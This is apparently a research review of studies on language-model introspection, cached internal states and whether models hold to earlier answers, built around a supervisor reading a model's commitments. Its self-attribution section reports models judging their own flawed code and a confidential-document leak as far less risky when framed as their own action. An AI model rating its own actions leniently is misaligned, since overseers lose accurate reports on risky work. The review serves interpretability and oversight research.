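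Models may also detect a disturbance without knowing what it contains. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that Qwen3-235B detected injections in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its wrong guesses about the concept, 75% were "apple". *Introspection or entropy?* found that, across 14 open models, asking about an injected thought of oceans produced about as many extra "yes" answers when the injected concept was unrelated, such as masquerades, as when it was oceans. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that different components influence whether a model reports an injection and which position it names.

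Even when models detect an edit, they may be reacting to irregularity in general. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that models asked to choose between an edited text, an edited internal state and no edit couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of edit apart. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. Lederman and Mahowald found detection rates of up to 32% in Llama 3.1 405B, while *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on the same model.

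These objections are weaker against the prefill experiment. Injecting the matching vector, for "bread", made models more likely to say that nothing had gone wrong. If they were only reacting to a disturbance, the injection should have made them more likely to report a problem, and a random word's vector should have had the same effect as the matching one. A tendency to agree with anything can't explain the difference between the two vectors either. *Introspection or entropy?* is sceptical about injected thoughts but accepts that some models use earlier internal representations to judge whether a prefilled reply was theirs.

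Lederman and Mahowald also ran a version that resembles a prefill, replacing the assistant's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with a stray word such as "Bread." Without an injection, neither of their models ever claimed to detect a thought, so an odd word in the transcript wasn't enough to trigger a report. The check behind the "bread" result may still only estimate how likely the word was. That would count as introspection by Lindsey's definition if the estimate came from stored predictions, but it's a much simpler ability than "introspection" usually suggests.

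### Meaning to say it and meaning to do it

People sometimes escape a promise by showing that it was a slip of the tongue, but a model's ability to disown some of its statements doesn't show that it treats the rest as binding. The intentions in these experiments concern what to say next. An agent that plans to contribute 1 but announces 3 to mislead the others means to say "3", so its announcement would pass the check.

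The check provides a way to recognise a past statement as intended even after preferences change, which a commitment state would need. Suppose the agent announces 3 of its own accord, and the payoffs then change so that it would prefer to give 1. It would still recognise the 3 as intended if it consulted the stored prediction, but not if it recomputed what it would say under the new payoffs. To keep its word, the agent would also have to give that record more weight than its new preference, and none of these experiments gave a model a reason to do so.

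An experimenter could combine the two by prefilling an announcement of 3 for an agent that would have said 5. In half the runs, the experimenter would first inject the concept of 3 so that the agent accepts the number as what it meant to say. If accepting the announcement makes the agent treat it as binding, contributions should be closer to 3 in those runs. The injection might also pull contributions towards 3 directly, so the experimenter would need to repeat it in games where another player makes the announcement.

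Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a model doesn't always follow statements it accepts as its own, and sometimes follows ones it disowns. When they inserted text at the start of Claude Opus 4.5's answer, in 28% of cases the model said the text wasn't its own but followed it anyway. When they fabricated an earlier turn, in 28% of cases it accepted the turn as its own and then gave the opposite preference. But the model hadn't broken a promise in those later cases. The user's request for "one final answer" about something like video games invited a change of mind, and nobody was relying on the first answer.

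## How an earlier answer is stored and read back

For an agent to keep a promise against its own interest, the promise has to influence its move. The agent could attend back to "I will contribute 3 tokens" just before moving and work out then that this was a promise. Or it could work this out while processing the announcement, store the result in the KV cache, and retrieve it when it moves. Both would fit the definition of a commitment state, but a supervisor could read the result right after the announcement only if it was stored then.

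The experiments below tested for stored confidence, stored facts about what characters believe, and concepts that researchers had planted in an earlier turn. None tested for a stored promise. The experiments show that models can store a result and retrieve it later, and how an experimenter can distinguish retrieving a result from computing it again.

### When a model works out its confidence

A model that has answered a question can rate how sure it is of the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked when the model computes that rating. Under their just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes it only when it has to give the rating, by attending back to the question and answer. Under their cached retrieval hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete and stores the evaluation.

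The researchers' main model was Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. It first answered trivia questions. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt, which described the answer as one "you previously provided". A line break followed the answer, then instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with the word "Confidence" and a colon, and the model gave its rating immediately after.

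The line break is a good place to look because it falls between the answer and the instructions, before the model has received any request for a rating. If the model's confidence is already represented there, the model evaluated the answer without being asked.

The researchers intervened on the residual stream at the line break, at the token after it (as a control) and at the final colon.

| Intervention | Line break | Next token | Final colon |
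|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards high or low confidence | Moves the rating, most at layers 21–25 | No effect | Moves the rating, most at layers 30–35 |
| Restoring the original activations after corrupting the answer | Recovers 24.3% of the lost confidence at layer 25 | −1.4% | Nearly full recovery in late layers |
| Replacing the activations with an average | Partly disrupts the rating, most at layer 25 | No effect | Partly disrupts it, after layer 30 |
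| Swapping in activations from another question | Moves the rating towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | No effect | The same, in later layers |

The steering direction came from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers. All 50 were correct, so the direction wasn't simply separating right from wrong. Steering at the colon just before the answer had no effect on the rating. The model's probabilities for the first word of its answer come from that position, so if the rating only reflected those probabilities, steering there should have changed it.

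For patching, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the embeddings of all the answer's tokens with averages, and the rating dropped to "No chance". They then restored the original activations at one position and layer, and measured recovery as the same kind of fraction as NLD. They point out that the corrupted answer was still affecting every other position, which would limit the recovery. But we'd also expect a partial recovery if the line break were only one of several places where the model keeps this information.

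The noising results also suggest that confidence is stored in several copies. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering, averaging away the activations at the line break had no more effect than doing so at the control token, although patching and swapping at the line break still worked. A probe read confidence more accurately as the reasoning text went on, and by the last token of that text it did about as well as at the line break. The model could therefore have read its confidence from the reasoning text instead of the line break.

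Swapping activations provides the best evidence that the line break holds confidence and not just the answer. Activations from another question also carry that question's content, which could disturb the rating regardless of the confidence they encode. The researchers therefore swapped activations from donor questions with the opposite confidence and from donors with the same confidence into the same recipients. Donors with the opposite confidence moved the rating toward their own confidence, beyond the disturbance that any swap caused.

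Probes alone would have been misleading, because they could also read confidence at the token after the line break, where no intervention had any effect. But they helped show what the line break contains. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and activations at the line break explained another 38%. The stored value seems to be an evaluation of the answer that goes beyond how probable its words were.

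### From the line break to the rating

To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, 12 layers at a time, and counted how often the rating changed. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the largest effect around layers 22–28. Stopping the final colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect around layers 30–36. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than blocking the control token. So the signal seems to go from the answer to the line break, then to the colon.

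With the original, longer prompt, stopping the colon from attending to the line break had no effect. But more than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between them, any of which could relay the stored value to the colon. When the researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to the line break, 20% of ratings changed.

A version of the just-in-time hypothesis also remains possible, in which the model computes a confidence from the answer at those instruction tokens and passes it to the colon, so the colon doesn't need to attend to the answer directly. In one of the experiments in the paper's appendix, blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings, but letting the line break alone attend to it reduced this to 40%. Information that passed through the line break was therefore enough to preserve many of the ratings but not all of them, so I'd treat cached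 retrieval as an important route here but not the only one.

### One record with several uses

A stored result is more useful if the model can consult it for different purposes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma whether its answer was right. They measured how well it told right answers from wrong ones using d′, which is 0 if the model approves both equally often. Corrupting the answer lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the drop.

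But averaging away the line break alone had no effect. At layer 27, averaging away the answer's last token left d′ at 0.82, and averaging away both left it at 0.31. The two positions apparently hold overlapping copies, so either can substitute for the other. A search for a stored promise will probably run into the same redundancy.

The record also helped predict whether the model would change its answer and whether the new answer would be right. For the second prediction, a probe at the line break scored an AUROC of 0.61 when the model had revised its own wrong answers, and 0.81–0.86 when the researchers had replaced the model's answer with a wrong one. The model seems to store an evaluation of whatever answer it reads, so it need not represent the answer as its own. In the confidence experiments, too, the answer appeared in a new prompt rather than in an earlier assistant message.

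*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) comes closest to finding a stored "commitment", at least in name. Models answered a question and later chose whether to commit the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In two Gemma models, the activations just after the answer predicted this choice before it had been mentioned. They reflected the choice more than whether the answer was correct, and the directions for choice and correctness were nearly perpendicular. Steering Gemma 4 along a confidence direction also changed how often it declined to answer.

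Kumaran calls this state "commit-readiness", a disposition to stand behind an answer. It exists before the model has committed to anything. An agent could be ready to stand behind "I will contribute 3" without having promised it, and a promise is supposed to hold even after that readiness is gone.

The stage that reads a record can also affect the result. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with about 3 billion parameters that gave high confidence ratings to wrong answers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones. The components that mattered most were in the middle and late layers and acted at the final token. The experiment doesn't show whether these components inflate the rating or pass on a value that was already too high. If they inflate it, the cache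 could hold a better estimate than the one the model reports. Similarly, an agent could store an accurate record of its promise but give it little weight when it acts.

### Finding the right record

An answer has only one confidence rating, but an agent in a token game has to retrieve its own from among several players' announcements. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how models make this kind of selection in short stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

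The researchers call the mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of identifying information. It stores one copy, the address, beside content it may need later, called the payload. It moves the other copy, the pointer, to the position where it needs the payload. The pointer shapes that position's query vector and the address shapes the earlier position's key vector, so the query matches the key and attention copies the payload to the later position.

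Here the identifying information is order: whether Carla is the first or second character, and whether the cup is the first or second object. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* had already found that models encode order in this way. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the process goes roughly like this:

1. In layers 20–34, the tokens for "Carla" and "cup" carry the labels "second character" and "second object".
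2. By layers 33–38, the token for "coffee" holds copies of both labels, together with its own label, "second drink". This ties the character, the object and the drink together.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their labels travel to the final token. There they match the labels at "coffee" and retrieve "second drink".
4. The final token holds "second drink" in layers 34–52. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses this label to look back again and fetch the word "coffee".

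The most convincing test uses a second story in which Carla comes first and the drinks are different, so the right answer is "tea". The researchers copied the final token's activations from this story into the original one. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", as we'd expect if the word itself had been copied. But copying them in layers 34–52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This would make sense if the copied activations encoded "first drink" and the model then looked up the first drink in the original story. The model gave the predicted answer consistently across 80 pairs of stories.

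Prakash and colleagues suggest why a model would learn to do this. The model processes a story before any question about it appears, so it helps to store facts in a form the model can retrieve for many possible questions. The same reasoning would apply to announcements in a game.

A variant of the experiment that is relevant to release adds a sentence to the end of the story: "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Bob now knows what is in the cup, so the right answer to a question about his belief changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The cache entries for "coffee" are already fixed, so the model seems to attach a label to the added sentence and look back to it from the question. To test this, the researchers copied activations from a story with such a sentence into one where Bob couldn't see Carla. Copying only the sentence's activations worked in layers 10–23, and copying only the activations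 of the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those layers, neither worked alone but copying both did, which fits an address and a pointer that have to match.

If models track release at all, they would need something similar, such as a record stored at the other players' "never mind" that the agent checks before acting on the 3. The comparison is limited because Prakash and colleagues aren't sure what this lookback retrieves, their stories have only two characters, and they analysed only stories that the models understood correctly. What Bob believes is also a question of fact, which a model can answer correctly without his belief influencing its own conduct.

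### A concept that stays in the cache

In these stories, the model could have answered by rereading the text. An experimenter can separate stored information from the text by changing the activations and leaving the words alone, as Lindsey did with "bread". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues did this across a whole turn of conversation in *Latent Introspection* (2026).

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. While the model processed a first user message and a fixed reply, the researchers injected a concept such as "death" or "programming" into layers 21–42. They then switched the injection off and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" They began the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that "yes" would come next.

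| Background information in the prompt | "Yes" without an injection | "Yes" after an injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| A document explaining how models could access their earlier states | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The text was the same with and without the injection, and no injection was active when the model answered, so the difference can only have come through the KV cache.

How well this works depends heavily on the prompt. With the literal question and no document, the average of the accuracies on injected and uninjected runs was 50.1%, about the same as guessing. It reached 84% when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and padded the prompt with meaningless filler. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A model may therefore have a record even when it denies having one.

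Evidence from the network's intermediate layers supports this. Activations from these layers were translated into word probabilities, as if each layer were the last. The "yes" signal appeared around layer 48 and came close to 100% around layers 58–62. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, so little of it showed in the final output.

The cache also held information about which concept had been injected. When the model had to choose from a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, its choices carried 0.61 bits of information about the injected concept without the document and 1.05 bits with the document. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The best condition reached 1.66 bits. In that condition, the researchers could identify "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

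It's less clear that the model recognised that a concept had been injected. The injection hardly changed its answers to plain factual questions, but it made "yes" up to 25.8 percentage points more likely on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the concept may simply have persisted and influenced later processing. This matters less for the question of storage, because either way a later turn used something that wasn't in the text. But the researchers put the concept there themselves, so the experiment shows that the cache can carry such a record but doesn't show that a model would write one when it makes a promise.

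### Where a promise might be stored

Researchers have found where language models store confidence, beliefs and content, but nobody has shown that any of these stores holds an obligation to stand by an earlier answer. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) finds a "commitment direction" at a model's earlier answer, but this direction is the difference between having said "Yes" and having said "No".

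An experimenter could start with the tokens that close the agent's message, because they come just after the announcement and Li and colleagues found that models record authorship there. The experimenter could copy the activations at those tokens from a game where the agent promised 5 into one where it predicted 3, and see whether the number or the firmness of the promise carries over. The confidence experiments suggest comparing this with a swap from "I expect to contribute 5", which also brings in a 5 from another game, but without the promise. If neither swap made a difference, the experimenter would still have to repeat both at several positions at once, since another copy of the information might be stored in the announcement itself.

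## Whether models hold to their earlier answers

A stored record of an earlier answer matters to a supervisor only if it changes what the model does next. To measure that, researchers ask a model the same question twice and vary whether it can see its first answer when it responds again. The model shows self-commitment if it is more likely to repeat that answer when it can see it, even though nobody asked for consistency. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, an ablation weakened the link between a model's earlier and later answers.

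A model could show self-commitment to a quiz answer without treating the answer as binding, since a quiz answer isn't a promise and changing it wrongs nobody. The model may be copying the answer, taking it as evidence, or keeping up a consistent character, and experiments differ in which of these explanations they can rule out.

### An answer shown or hidden

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3. They recorded the model's probability for each option and then asked again. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx", a comparison that can't be run on people because they can't forget an answer on request. The prompt also included advice attributed to another language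 model. The researchers invented this adviser and set its answers and its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was also replaced with "xx".

Overall, Gemma changed 13.1% of its earlier answers when it could see them and 32.5% when they were hidden. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. When an adviser disagreed, it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, after the human tendency to view an option more favorably after choosing it.

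Some changes to hidden answers are due to chance, because the software drew each answer at random from the model's probabilities. A model that gives one of two options 75% both times will give different answers in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of cases. But the researchers also measured the probabilities directly. Without advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was almost exactly right on average when the answer was hidden, and 0.21 too high when it was visible. The extra confidence was a mistake, because a random draw from Gemma's own probabilities added almost no information about the city. The evidence account could still be right, since a model can give evidence too much weight.

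### How much is copying

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model was just copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, and always replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, whereas a model that ignored the question and copied would have kept them. When it saw the answer it had really given, it changed 8.8%.

This rules out blind copying, but it does not rule out a weaker bias towards the visible option. Suppose seeing an option adds 2 to its log-odds. An option the model had given a 40% chance would rise to 83%, while one it had given a 0.1% chance would rise only to 0.7%. Such a bias could change many guesses about latitude but hardly any judgements about even numbers.

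Another control used invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. If the bias came from the model relying on the prompt over its memory, it should have disappeared, because the facts were now in the prompt. But the model still changed only 17.2% of visible answers, compared with 33.2% of hidden ones.

Copying does seem to matter when the same answer appears repeatedly. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult science questions with four options, after planting one randomly chosen wrong option ten times in the assistant's earlier turns. In seven open-weight models, 75–99% of later mistakes were that same option, compared with the 33% expected if mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong options. The evidence account can also explain this result, because a model might have trusted the planted answers as its own earlier work.

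Open-ended questions show copying more clearly, because they have no single correct wording that an earlier reply could be evidence for. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 49 different replies in 50 attempts at a typical question from one set of real user queries. When the conversation history repeated one of its replies five times, it gave about eight. A single suggestion from the user also cut the number to 28, so the effect doesn't require the repeated text to be labeled as the assistant's.

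### Whose answer it was

Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The choice-supportive bias disappeared, with Gemma changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. If the bias came from copying the visible answer, it should be the same whoever gave that answer, so this result is better evidence against copying than the even-number test. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency.

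The evidence account could still explain the result, because the prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown. The prompt did state the adviser's accuracy, and when the adviser agreed with a hidden answer, Gemma almost never changed that answer. So Gemma gives weight to another model's agreement, at least when the prompt includes some information about that model. A fairer comparison would attribute the first answer to a model that, like Gemma, is right about 75% of the time.

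Ownership also matters less when the earlier turn includes reasoning. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), showing a model its own correct answer and reasoning reduced the effect of a note naming a wrong answer by 22.3 percentage points. Quoting the same material but attributing it to someone else produced a similar reduction. This fits the evidence account, since a model can check and reuse an argument whoever wrote it.

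Seeing its own reasoning also made the model less likely to correct wrong answers. A note naming the right answer corrected 80.2% of them when the model couldn't see its earlier turn, but only 23.3% when it could see its own reasoning. If the note also explained why the answer was right, it corrected 71.4%, so the model resisted unexplained corrections more than explained ones.

Models can be more likely to abandon an answer when told that they wrote the argument against it. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against what they had just said. Telling them that they had written it in an earlier session raised the rate of changed answers by 7.1 points on average. The increase was 18.7 points in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters but only 2.9 in one with 35 billion. Nobody had relied on the argument, so treating it as a binding commitment is a poor explanation for the change.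 The models might have given more weight to reasoning presented as their own, or favored agreement with what they had apparently said before.

Nam and colleagues also compared how much the assistant's words and the user's words influenced models. Three leading models answered yes or no to controversial questions, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor employees. They abandoned their usual stance in under 5% of replies by default, in 18% when the user took the opposite view, and in 28% when an earlier assistant message did. On spatial reasoning problems, however, a wrong answer reduced accuracy slightly less when it came from the assistant (37% on average) than when it came from the user (39%).

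### Giving way to criticism

The latitude experiment also found an opposite tendency, to give too much weight to disagreement. If c is the model's confidence in its answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, an ideal reasoner who hears the adviser disagree should move to a confidence of

(1 − a)c / [(1 − a)c + a(1 − c)].

If a model is 0.80 confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. When Gemma's earlier answer was hidden from it, disagreement changed its confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average. At that rate, its confidence would fall from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would usually switch answers. When the adviser agreed, the change was about 1.1 times the ideal amount. When the earlier answer was visible, disagreement still had about twice the ideal effect, after the researchers allowed for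 the boost in confidence from seeing the answer.

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so the formula leaves c unchanged. But when such an adviser disagreed with a hidden answer, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 0.77.

GPT-4o showed a strong choice-supportive bias but very little resistance to criticism. Without advice, it changed its earlier answer 0.7% of the time when that answer was visible and 35.2% of the time when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, those rates rose to 83.8% and 87.9%.

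Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may make models too deferential. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that any new claim in the prompt might sway a model, whether or not it comes from the user. Its design attributes the same kind of false claim to different sources and varies whether the user will see the answer. The latitude experiment can't separate these explanations, because the user was reporting another model's disagreement.

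GPT-4o's readiness to change a factual answer after criticism is weak evidence about how it would treat a promise. Someone who said a city was at 25.3 should change their mind if the evidence changes, but someone who promised to contribute 3 tokens still owes them after hearing that contributing 1 would earn more.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In its simplest form, self-commitment leads a model to favour a particular answer, but a model's history can also affect how well it does the next task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to many common words. At each turn, the user named a word and the model added its number to a running total.

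If a model got every step right with the same probability p, its chance of a perfect run would fall to one half after about

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. At 99% accuracy, that's 69 steps. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models in this test, fell below one half within 15 turns, although it was almost perfect on the first. Models' accuracy on single turns also declined as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen proportion of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the history gave 40 when the true total was 37, and the next word was worth 12, 52 counted as correct. Accuracy still fell as the proportion of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

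Earlier errors still made even models with over 200 billion parameters less accurate. Text length was no longer much of a problem for these models, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. The accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and reinforcement learning may also have taught them to aim for a correct result over a likely continuation. Telling models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, while removing older turns from the context helped.

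Copying an old total would be a mistake after a correct history too, so it doesn't explain why wrong histories do more damage. Binding doesn't explain it either, because giving wrong sums doesn't commit the model to giving more of them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model continues its context in the most likely way, and after many wrong sums the most likely next sum is another wrong one. That is close to the character account, in which the model would be playing an assistant who is bad at arithmetic. But the errors might also work as misleading examples of the task. Putting the same errors in user messages would help distinguish these explanations, because only the character account requires the errors to be the assistant's.

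In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced all earlier assistant replies in real conversations with a placeholder. Quality, as rated by a judge model, fell only modestly. One-sentence summaries often worked better than the full replies. This is partly because 36.4% of users' later messages made sense on their own.

Another model checked 729 of GPT-5.2's responses for over-reliance on past replies and flagged 104, or 14.3%. The most common problem was following an earlier reply when the user had since asked for something else. In one example from the study, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead." The model switched methods but kept a UMAP setting, which introduced a bug.

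For 96 of the flagged turns, the researchers replaced the assistant's replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the judge no longer found over-reliance in any of them. This rules out length as the cause. It doesn't show whether it matters that the replies were presented as the model's own, because a random Wikipedia passage is unlikely to contain an old setting that the model could carry over. The original replies also came from logged conversations, so GPT-5.2 hadn't written them. It may have treated them as its own because they were labeled as the assistant's, or used them as it would use any relevant text.

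After one of these replacements, GPT-5.2 told the user that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and apologised. At least in that case, accepting the nonsense as its own wasn't enough to make the model continue it.

### Judging its own work

A model can also favour its earlier action without repeating it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate how correct or risky actions such as code changes were. The same text appeared either in a user message in a new conversation or as the model's own earlier turn. Models often rated the action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier turn.

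For code changes, the researchers could compare the ratings with test results. In a new conversation, the ratings separated working code from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the code appeared in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. In another setting, comments planted in the code had led the model to write insecure code, which it was five times as likely to approve when the code was presented as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action.

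The leniency mostly disappeared when the researchers put another model's code in the assistant turn, so the assistant label alone doesn't explain it. Stating who wrote the code also had little effect. In a new conversation, average scores typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the code to the model, to another model or to nobody.

Real authorship matters even though the model receives prefilled text in the same way as its own. In the previous-turn test, the researchers pasted the model's saved code back into an assistant message and the leniency remained, so the act of writing can't be essential. The difference must lie in the text, which contains choices that this model was likely to make.

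Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. The cue could be the lower uncertainty that G. and Lindsey found when models read their own text. But the model might not need to recognise anything. Whatever made a flawed line of code seem reasonable when the model wrote it could make it seem reasonable again later in the same conversation. This effect may not carry over to a new conversation.

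Some models were also lenient about risky computer actions that they hadn't generated, so the leniency doesn't always depend on real authorship. Varying Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget had no consistent effect, although switching to reasoning models helped in the running-total task. A model rating a questionable action still has that action in front of it, whereas the models that reasoned about sums could ignore their earlier mistakes.

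Copying can't explain a lenient score, because the score doesn't repeat anything in the code. A model might treat having written the code as evidence that it's good, but then telling the model it wrote the code should also raise the score, unless the model doesn't believe it. The character account fits more easily, since people often defend their own work. The model hadn't committed to rating the code favourably, so the result doesn't support the claim that models treat their earlier statements as binding.

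Authorship also matters when interpreting studies with planted histories, because a model may treat an unfamiliar wrong answer differently from one it would have given itself. Sinha and colleagues, for example, used artificial totals, so their experiment may understate how much a model's real mistakes affect it.

### When an earlier choice turns out badly

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it, a tendency known as escalation of commitment. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*. The model played an executive who put $10 million into one of two divisions and learned five years later how that division had done. The model then divided another $20 million between the two. In other runs, a predecessor had made the first investment.

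| Who chose the division | Later funding after bad results | Later funding after good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model gave a failing division slightly less money after choosing it than after inheriting it, whereas escalating its own commitments would have meant giving it more. In 500 runs as an adviser, the model never supported another executive's plan to put more money into a failing division.

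Escalation did appear when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They favoured the failing division in 99.2% of runs when they were equals and in 46.2% when one had the final say. These figures need caution because the reported allocations are inconsistent. The average share for one division was 99.2% among equals and 46.2% in the other group. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73%, but the paper reports 48.7%. The pairs also had no comparison runs in which the earlier investment had succeeded, so their preference may not have come from commitment to a failing choice.

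In the last version, the system message described an executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. The executive was going through a divorce, had tuition to pay, and held stock options tied to the division. On average, o4-mini gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. But the executive's history was part of the assigned role, and o4-mini had made no earlier choice in the conversation. It may have been playing an executive who was stubborn or who wanted to protect their stock options.

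The runs in which the model decided alone are evidence against copying and against a general habit of standing by past decisions, at least for o4-mini in this task. They fit the evidence account well, because the first choice was no longer a good guide once the bad results arrived. They resemble a token game in which the payoffs change after the announcement, except that the executive had never promised the division more money, so cutting its funding didn't break a commitment to anyone.

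## What inside the model carries the pull of an earlier answer

When a model keeps an answer because it can see that it gave it, its activations must carry that influence to the later turn. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong reports finding a direction in the residual stream that carries it in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Removing that single direction from each model eliminated most of the earlier answer's pull. Armstrong calls it the "commitment direction", but the experiments did not test everything that name implies.

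### A difference of one token

Armstrong asked two different questions about one subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess mainly a hobby?", whereas the latitude experiment repeated the same question. The model played a randomly selected adult answering an opinion survey in single words. Armstrong wrote the model's first answer, "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in another, and measured how likely the model then was to answer "Yes" to the second question. The two conversations differ in only one token, so any difference in the model's later processing must start there. The 3,600 ordered pairs of questions covered 120 subjects, including chess, tomatoes and politicians.

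Armstrong calls the strength of the pull the coupling:

κ = ℓ(after Yes) − ℓ(after No),

where ℓ = log P(Yes) − log P(No) for the second answer. Suppose a model calls chess mainly a hobby with a probability of 40% after saying it's a sport, and 60% after saying it isn't. The two values of ℓ are −0.41 and 0.41, so κ is about −0.8.

In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, most pairs had a negative coupling, meaning that one "Yes" made the next less likely. This can still be consistent, since someone who has just called chess a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby. Self-commitment here is therefore not a tendency to repeat the same word. The exception is Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model, which appears to copy its earlier answer. Every coupling in that model was positive, and the first answer moved the probability of a second "Yes" by 71 percentage points on average.

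In the other models the average change was 6 to 22 points, and many shifts would never change the actual answer. In about two thirds of the tests on instruction-tuned models, the model assigned at least 99% probability to its second answer when asked the second question alone.

### Finding the direction and removing it

For each question, Armstrong subtracted the residual stream at the answer token after "No" from the residual stream at the same token after "Yes". He then averaged these differences over many questions to get one direction per layer.

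If "Yes" changed the activations in a similar way for two questions, answering one tended to push the answer to the other in the same direction. The correlation between the similarity of these changes and the effect of one answer on the other ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models. It shrank but didn't disappear when Armstrong controlled for similarity in the questions' wording.

Armstrong added the Yes-minus-No difference to the answer token in the "No" conversation, one layer at a time, to find the layers at which information about the answer reaches later tokens. Adding it in early layers reproduced the whole coupling. Adding it in late layers had little effect, because information about the "No" had already reached the later tokens. This transfer happened at around layers 4–20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 15–27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

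Armstrong then ablated the shared direction across these layers, replacing each state h with

h − ((h · g) − m) g.

Here g is the direction, h · g is the state's coordinate along it, and m is the average coordinate on ordinary text. If the coordinate is 7 after "Yes" and 1 after "No", and m is 3, ablation sets both to 3. Ablating g left at most 15% of the coupling in any model. When Armstrong grouped the pairs by the model's confidence, the maximum was 17%. Ablating a random direction in the instruction-tuned models left 75–106% of the coupling.

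The edit covered every token, including those of the second question. When Armstrong ablated the direction only at the first answer, in one layer, 16–88% of the coupling remained in the instruction-tuned models. So the near-total removal may come partly from changes in how the model forms its second answer. If the ablation makes "Yes" and "No" harder to tell apart at that point, the second answer will respond less to any influence, not just to earlier turns. Ablating a random direction doesn't control for this, because a random direction has no special connection with saying yes or no. A better control would check whether a user's stated opinion could still sway the second answer after the ablation.

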